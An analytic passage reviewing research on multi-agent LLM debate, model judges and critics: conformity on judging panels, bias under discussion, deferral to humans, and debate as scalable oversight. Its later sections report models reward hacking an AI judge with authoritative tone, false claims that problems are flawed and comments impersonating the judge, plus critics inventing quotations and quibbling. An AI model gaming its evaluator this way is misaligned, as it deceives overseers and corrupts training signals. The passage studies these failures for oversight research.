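Shu also found that 96.3% of the flips in the real debate went toward the majority of the judge's peers, but this is weak evidence of conformity because most of the agreement appeared even without peers. With only two possible verdicts, a dissenting judge that changes its verdict always joins the majority. The flips in the no-peer control must mostly have gone the same way, since unanimity nearly doubled there too.

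The random verdicts are meant to be better evidence because they contain no information about the solution. Of the flips judges made after seeing them, 89.5% went toward the displayed majority, and Shu infers that the judges followed whatever they were shown. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' usual rate. With six verdicts shown, about 99% of the majorities would be "correct". The result therefore shows little more than that nine in ten flips went from "incorrect" to "correct", and judges might make the same change after rereading the solution without seeing any verdicts. Making half of the random verdicts "incorrect" would distinguish between the two explanations.

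Individual judges also changed their verdicts about as often after seeing random peers as after seeing real ones. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing real peers and 1.7% after seeing random ones, while Doubao changed 26.1% in both cases. The ranking of the seven judges by how often they changed their verdicts was almost identical in the two conditions. This suggests that much of the change came from how unstable each judge already was.

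Peers did have some effect. Judges reached unanimity on 17 more solutions when they saw their peers' actual verdicts than when they only took a second look, and on another 12 when they also saw the reasons. In one case, a judge that had found a real bug in the code withdrew its objection, explaining that most reviewers considered the solution correct.

These results seem to contradict what Batra and colleagues found in debates. In their study, peers' reasoning changed agents' decisions more than peers' answers alone did, and much of the disagreement remained when agents reflected alone.

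The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Batra and colleagues recorded how far a message shifted the odds between two answers, and tested answers and reasons separately. Shu counted unanimous verdicts and added the reasons last. By then 89.6% of the verdicts were unanimous, so the reasons could have raised that share by at most 10.4 percentage points. Shu's judges also saw only the first 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the argument.

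The tasks differ as well. Code is either correct or incorrect, and most of these solutions were correct, so a general drift toward "correct" on reconsideration would by itself create agreement. Many of Batra and colleagues' questions had more options or concerned values, so an agent that changed its answer would not necessarily move closer to the others. The controls were also worded differently. Shu asked for a careful second look, and Hao and colleagues' controls showed that such wording can itself make models change their answers more often. Nobody appears to have applied both measures to the same debates, so how much each difference matters is unknown. In both experiments, though, debate raised agreement far more than accuracy.

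### Whether discussion amplifies judging biases

Even when they work alone, model judges tend to favour the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, or the one that most people are said to prefer. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes these biases worse. A judge scored two answers to a question, and a critic commented on the scores. The judge then revised or kept its scores, and this continued for up to three rounds.

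The researchers ran each discussion twice, once normally and once with a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the two answers. They also padded one answer with extra text, added a claim that most people preferred it, or asked the judges to reason first. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. The table gives this rate, in percent, after swapping the answers in 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies.

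| Judge and critic | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with itself | 82.1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with itself | 79.3 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with itself | 81.4 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a critic unaffected by order | 79.3 | 81.7 | 83.1 |

Ma and colleagues found that consistency fell after the first round in all nine pairings of ordinary models, for all four changes and on both sets of questions. They conclude that debate amplifies bias. But the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and a judge under pressure to change its scores may become less predictable rather than more biased. If so, two discussions of the same prompt would also end differently more often, and measuring how often they do would show how much of the fall is bias. A general loss of stability would explain why four unrelated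 changes had similar effects.

The last row of the table is more encouraging because discussion made GPT-4o-mini slightly more consistent than it had been alone. The critic in that row was a Qwen model that other researchers had modified so that the order of the answers cannot influence it. Discussion therefore need not do harm if one participant lacks this sensitivity to answer order.

Ma and colleagues also had several models judge independently, with another model, the meta-judge, reading their verdicts and either picking one or writing its own. Consistency stayed within about two points of a single judge's. With four independent verdicts to read, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the second set of questions. These results favour collecting verdicts separately, although they measure stability rather than whether the verdicts are correct.

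### Overruling a majority, or declining to act

If a panel has already conferred, a user can still try to find the verdicts that a dissenter got right. To do this, He and colleagues built a program called Minority Sentinel, using the debates among three agents in which the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of the two-to-one splits. The agents answered questions instead of judging answers, but the voting problem is the same.

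The program is a small statistical classifier built from decision trees. It estimates the probability that the dissenter is right from 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents changed their answers, how many endorsements each side received and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. It overrules the majority only when that probability is high. It overruled 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and made the decision instead, it overruled 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

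The classifier's gain is probably somewhat too high, because He et al. chose the cut-off for each of the six test sets using the same labelled debates they then scored it on. With one cut-off for all six sets, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.1 points. The gain was largest on school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were right, and much smaller on commonsense questions, where three of five were right.

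The method can only side with a minority, so it also needs at least one agent to dissent. In He et al., agents still disagreed on 39% of questions after two rounds of debate, perhaps because each had a different role and one was told to resist conformity. Shu's judges disagreed on less than 1% of solutions after three rounds, so the method could have changed almost none of their verdicts.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, offer a method for handling unanimous answers called conformal social choice. It determines whether a system should act on the group's answer or pass the question to a person, but doesn't try to correct the group.

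1. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
2. On a set of questions with known answers, the system records the average probability that the group gave to each right answer.
3. It sets a cut-off low enough that at least 95% of the right answers are above it.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person decides.

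The cut-off depends on how well the agents know a subject. After the last round it was 26% for mathematics, so usually a single option remained. For law it was 0.3%, and nearly seven of the ten options remained on average.

Wang and colleagues tested this method with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimous and wrong on 23.9% of these. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, 586 unanimous answers were wrong and 3,434 were right. The method flagged 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. Because right answers were far more common, about seven in ten flagged answers were right, and a person would have reviewed them unnecessarily. About 4% of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

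The method's performance varied widely by subject. In law, it flagged 97.5% of wrong answers but also 95.9% of right ones, so it sent nearly every answer to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of wrong answers. A much simpler rule, which flags an answer if its average probability is below 95%, did about as well overall, flagging 79.4% of wrong answers and 26.8% of right ones.

The more elaborate method adds a guarantee that the remaining options include the right answer at least 95% of the time. That rate is an average over all questions, and the guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. The round must also be chosen in advance, so the guarantee does not hold if the system stops as soon as one option is left. Still, the probabilities contained a warning sign that was missing from the unanimous votes, so a system that stores only the votes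 loses useful information.

Both methods need questions with known answers for training. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for debates that have no right answer, such as those about city planning. One measure gives a low score to a debate in which most of the convergence happens in a single round, as it did among Shu's judges. A low score would mark the debate as suspicious but could not show that the judges had copied one another, because Shu's no-peer control also produced most of the agreement in one step. Some of the other measures give more weight to better-justified changes of mind. A model judge grades the justifications, so its errors affect these measures.

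### Checking before the judges confer

Shu recommends consulting outside evidence before the judges reconsider their verdicts or see one another's, because an outside check that replaces one of the seven judges can shift the count by at most one vote. It can change the majority only when the vote is 4 to 3, and only if it replaces one of the four majority judges and disagrees with that judge. A wider vote, such as 5 to 2, keeps the same majority however accurate the check is.

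Shu's check ran each solution on a fixed fifth of its tests. On the 291 solutions, Shu replaced each judge in turn with the check, making 2,037 replacements per round. Eight replacements in the blind round changed the majority verdict, all for the better, and none did in the three later rounds. The eight corrections come from only two solutions, each counted once for every majority judge that the check could replace, so they are too few to show how much a check helps. Among the 98 solutions in the full set that split the judges 4 to 3, the check raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points, but the uncertainty range of −1.1 to 12.6 points includes zero.

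The zeros after the debate are mainly due to the voting rule, which gave the check one vote in seven. That is a poor use of the check, because its tests are among those that define a correct solution, so a solution that fails one is wrong however many judges approve of it. Shu also let the check overrule the panel after the debate, which produced one right reversal and two wrong ones. The wrong reversals must have involved solutions that passed the check but failed some other test. Overruling the panel only when a solution failed the check would have produced no wrong reversals in any round, but it would have corrected at most one of the panel's 22 errors. The small number of tests therefore limited the check at least as much as its timing did.

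The better argument for checking early is cost. A full set of tests or an expert's review may be too expensive to apply to every case, and the blind votes help identify which cases to check. In Shu's full set, the 4-to-3 votes made up 16% of the solutions and contained about a third of the panel's errors. After one exchange, only two 4-to-3 votes remained among the solutions Shu could follow.

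## A single model judge or critic facing an argued answer

A split vote on a panel can flag a doubtful case, but many evaluations use a single model and lack this signal. That model often reads an argument along with the answer, so its accuracy depends partly on whether it can distinguish a sound argument from a merely confident one.

### A calm true answer against a confident false one

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a single model judge on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model received the right answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully, with instructions to show no doubt. A third read both in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither side could reply to the other.

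The override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

The confidence in a verdict is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the larger of the probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" after they are scaled to add up to 1. For example, a rating of 4 and a scaled probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

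Suppose a judge gets three questions right with a confidence of 0.5 each and one wrong with a confidence of 0.9. The plain override rate is 25%, and the weighted rate is 0.9 / 2.4, or 37.5%. If the confidence in the wrong verdict were 0.3, the weighted rate would be 16.7%. A weighted rate above the plain one means the judge is more confident on average when it is wrong. The weighted rate doesn't measure the judge's overall confidence, because halving every confidence value leaves the rate unchanged.

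The judges were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the limit on each argument ranged from 30 to 300 words. For most judges, the weighted rate was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. Above that, it climbed again for Mistral 7B, rose slightly for Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.2 8B, and stayed comparatively low for Phi-4 14B. Phi-4's reported confidence also stayed fairly high when it was wrong, while Llama's and Qwen 14B's confidence in their wrong verdicts fell as the arguments got longer.

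These results don't show whether the arguments misled the judge or it would have answered wrongly without them. One question describes a historic Spanish football club with a white and black kit and asks for the rest of its name after "Real". The right answer is Real Union, and the confident debater argued for Real Madrid. A small model might pick Real Madrid without reading any argument. The debater arguing for the false answer also always used the forceful tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much tone mattered. Asking the judge the same questions without arguments would address the first problem, and swapping the two tones would address the second.

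### Judged debate when the judge lacks the evidence

Judged debate is meant to make the contest fairer by letting both sides argue their best and answer each other. The best-known test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo had access to the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. A software tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

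Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. They assigned the advisor the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single advisor | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge that always believed the advisor would be right 50% of the time, and the model judge did little better. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not being able to read it.

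The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions and keeping the one that another model preferred. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisors did. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had reported the same pattern when comparing skilled human debaters with weaker AI ones.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect it. The experiment therefore shows that debate can bring hidden evidence to a judge, a narrower result than showing that a judge can recognise the better argument.

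*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advisor on every type of task. The single advisor was easy to beat, however, because it was again wrong half the time.

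When only the debaters had the source text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone, but giving the judge the text worked better than debate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared with answering alone.

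Kenton and colleagues also separately analyzed cases where the advisor, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions without a hidden source, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges accepted a single advisor's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Such a judge can still have high accuracy, since accepting every answer would make it right 84% of the time without catching any errors. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

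### Stronger debaters and judges in 2026

The models in those two experiments are now several generations old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a newer test in which no model had to defend an assigned side. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, another copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The test compared this setup with one in which the strong model argued without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the judge had the full problem and solution.

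The table shows the change in macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without → with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
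| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

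Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it recognises correct solutions better than the judge does and if the judge treats its objections as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The drop in checking did no visible harm in these pairs, probably because the critic was about as accurate as the judge, but it could do harm with a worse or dishonest critic.

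In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with assigned sides and no hidden text. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% before reading a debate to 90.4% after it (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Most of the other model judges had no comparable gain, which makes GPT-5.2 a clear exception to the claim in the paper's title.

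The accuracy of human judges who heard a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while that of judges who heard a single advisor went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker support for debate than it looks, because there were only two options and people who started at 41% would have improved to 50% by guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart and differed by only about nine after the arguments. Judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 92 and 80 people, so a nine-point gap could easily be chance.

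### Keeping an advocate for the right answer

In an open debate, the agents with the right answer may give it up in the first exchange, leaving nobody to argue for it. If one of two debaters is instead assigned to defend the right answer to the end, the judge still reads the case for it in the last round, however persuasive the opponent has been.

Telling models to disagree has less effect than pairing models from different families. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* describes committees in which two copies of one model were told to be hostile. Even so, 71.3% of their replies reported leaning towards agreement and only 12.0% towards disagreement. When the two members came from different model families, 43.7% of replies leaned towards disagreement.

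Assigning sides may not be enough to make debaters defend different answers. Carro and colleagues were concerned that their debaters, which had been trained to be truthful, would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one line of argument consistent with its side. Without such a rule, a judge could read two nominally opposed speeches and find no real defence of one of the answers.

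The benefit of assigned sides is an inference from how the two kinds of debate work, because none of these experiments ran the same questions both ways. Assigning sides also fails predictably when neither option is right, since both debaters then defend an error. Experimenters avoid this by using the answer key to choose the options, which is impossible when the correct answer is unknown. Another predictable failure is that the honest debater may argue badly. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was a weak case for the right one, usually because of poorly chosen quotations.

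Finally, the judge may know too little to test what it reads. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. People who were unsure found both equally persuasive, and false claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Each person heard only one model, so an opponent might have helped. But a judge most needs a debate when it is unsure, and truth had no advantage with unsure people in these conversations. The judge can't rely on the debaters' own estimates of winning instead, since both sides tend to overrate their chances.

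### When a critic hears the author's reply

A model critic faces a similar problem in a different order. It reads an answer, raises an objection, and may then receive a reply from the answer's author. It can then err by withdrawing a valid objection, which is a form of caving, or by holding to a false one, which is stubbornness.

In an invented case, 40 of 100 answers are wrong. The critic objects to 30 of the wrong answers and to 6 of the 60 right ones. The models that wrote the answers reply to every objection, and the critic then drops 10 valid objections and 3 false ones.

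| | Before the replies | After the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 10 | 20 |
| Right answers blocked | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 84 | 77 |
| Share of objections that are valid | 83% | 87% |

The critic drops half of its false objections and only a third of its valid ones, so the replies help it tell them apart. But it started with five valid objections for every false one, so it drops more valid objections than false ones in total, and its decisions get worse. To break even, it would have to drop false objections at five times the rate of valid ones. A larger share of the remaining objections are valid, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that the critic had improved.

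The effect of the replies depends on how many answers are wrong. If the same critic, with the same rates, reads 1,000 answers of which only 100 are wrong, it raises 75 valid objections and 90 false ones. After reading the replies, it drops 25 of the valid objections and 45 of the false ones, so it makes 20 more correct decisions than before.

Whether the replies help also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the first case, ten more wrong answers and three more right ones pass because of the replies. That is an improvement only if blocking a right answer is more than 3.3 times as bad as passing a wrong one.

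### What happens to model reviewers after a rebuttal

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They then answered each review with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rise was 0.42 for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT.

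Wang and colleagues measured these changes against the original scores, so part of the rise could come from reviewing a paper a second time. Random variation between reviews probably doesn't explain the rise alone, because it should have lowered some scores. A tendency to give higher scores on a second review would fit the results, and a control that repeats the review without a rebuttal could test for it.

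When conference reviewers change their scores, they also almost always raise them, but they change them much less often than the models did. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025 in which 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same after the rebuttal, 17% to 23% rose and about 1% fell. ICLR authors could correct real misunderstandings and report new experiments, whereas the models raised their scores in response to confidence alone. The comparison is rough because the ICLR figures are for individual scores and the model figures are for papers, whose scores may combine both models.

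A higher score after a rebuttal also doesn't necessarily mean a worse review, since some of the original criticism may have been wrong. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), though, model reviewers performed systematically worse after rebuttal rounds, and the paper suggests they may have deferred too much to authors. If the rebuttals had mostly corrected false objections, performance should have improved.

These studies don't give rates for the two errors in the worked case, because they report changes in scores and overall performance without counting how many withdrawn objections were valid. To get those rates, an experimenter would need answers whose correctness is known and objections already labelled valid or false. Half the replies would contain the evidence needed to settle the objection, where such evidence exists, and half would be confident but offer none. The critic would also reconsider some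 objections without any reply, so that the experimenter could measure how many it drops anyway.

Stronger judges can be much steadier on tasks they can check. In the three pairs that benefited from a critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, giving the author and critic a chance to rebut left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. The critics had to keep their original position, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have withdrawn an objection.

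### From a verdict to a training reward

Errors after a reply become more serious if the verdicts are used to train the author. The mechanism would work as follows.

1. A model writes an answer, a critic objects, and the model replies.
2. The critic, or a judge that has read the exchange, gives a final verdict.
3. The verdict becomes the reward for everything the model wrote, including the reply.
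4. If confident replies often remove valid objections, wrong answers with confident replies earn more reward.
5. The model therefore produces more such replies, and more of its errors pass.

In the worked case, replies to the critic weaken the incentive to be right. Suppose each answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if the critic blocks it. Before the replies, a wrong answer earns 0.25 on average and a right one 0.90, a difference of 0.65. After the replies, the averages are 0.50 and 0.95, and the difference falls to 0.45. Replying adds 0.25 to the average reward of a wrong answer but 0.05 to that of a right one, so skill at replying is rewarded five times as much when the answer is wrong. If the model learned to talk the critic out of every objection, all answers would earn 1, and the reward would no longer favour correct ones.

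This chain is an inference, but researchers have observed parts of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Here the reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

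When the model wrote solutions with no critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It learned to write in an authoritative tone, to claim that problems were flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to persuade a judge instead of solving the problem. Without a critic, however, the experiment could not show whether one would withdraw an objection.

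In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the author did not. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop.

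The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In one version, the author could also reply to the critic and received a reward for the reply. This is the closest the experiments came to the mechanism above. The author's replies became pushier, with bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but both the judge and the author were more accurate with these replies than without them.

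The likely reason is that the critic, facing the weakened judge, had begun to invent quotations and falsely claim that the author had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed, but a reply gave the author a chance to expose these falsehoods. Rewarding replies can therefore improve the verdicts even while encouraging aggressive rhetoric, if false objections are the larger problem.

Another result counts against the assumption that training will always favor persuasion over correctness. Kenton and colleagues instructed the author to give wrong answers, and training soon taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They suggest that being correct was the easier way to win. But mathematical errors are relatively easy to expose, and none of these training runs used tasks where correctness is a matter of judgment.

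### A critic that never gives way

Having the critic ignore replies and never withdraw an objection becomes a worse rule as the author improves. In the case with 40 wrong answers out of 100, such a critic would do better than one that sometimes yields, with 84 correct decisions instead of 77. In the case with 100 wrong answers out of 1,000, it would do worse. Successful training moves a model from the first situation towards the second, because the author makes fewer errors and false objections become a larger share of all objections.

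This also distorts what the author model learns. Replying to the critic can't increase its reward, so it has no incentive to explain a step that the critic misunderstood. It may instead learn to avoid correct methods that the critic tends to reject, and to write answers that attract no objections.

Kenton and colleagues' trained critic developed this kind of stubbornness. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the author had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. The reward encouraged this because a critic that conceded gave the author the win. With the ordinary judge, the quibbles seldom won a majority of its eight votes, so they did limited damage. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote more and won on almost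 every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the author became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for honesty instead. They used the true answers to reward it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, including when the author's solution was correct. The critic learned this only slowly, although in another run it had readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn to follow a correct argument, and a judge that resists every argument gives an honest critic as little to learn from as one that accepts every argument.
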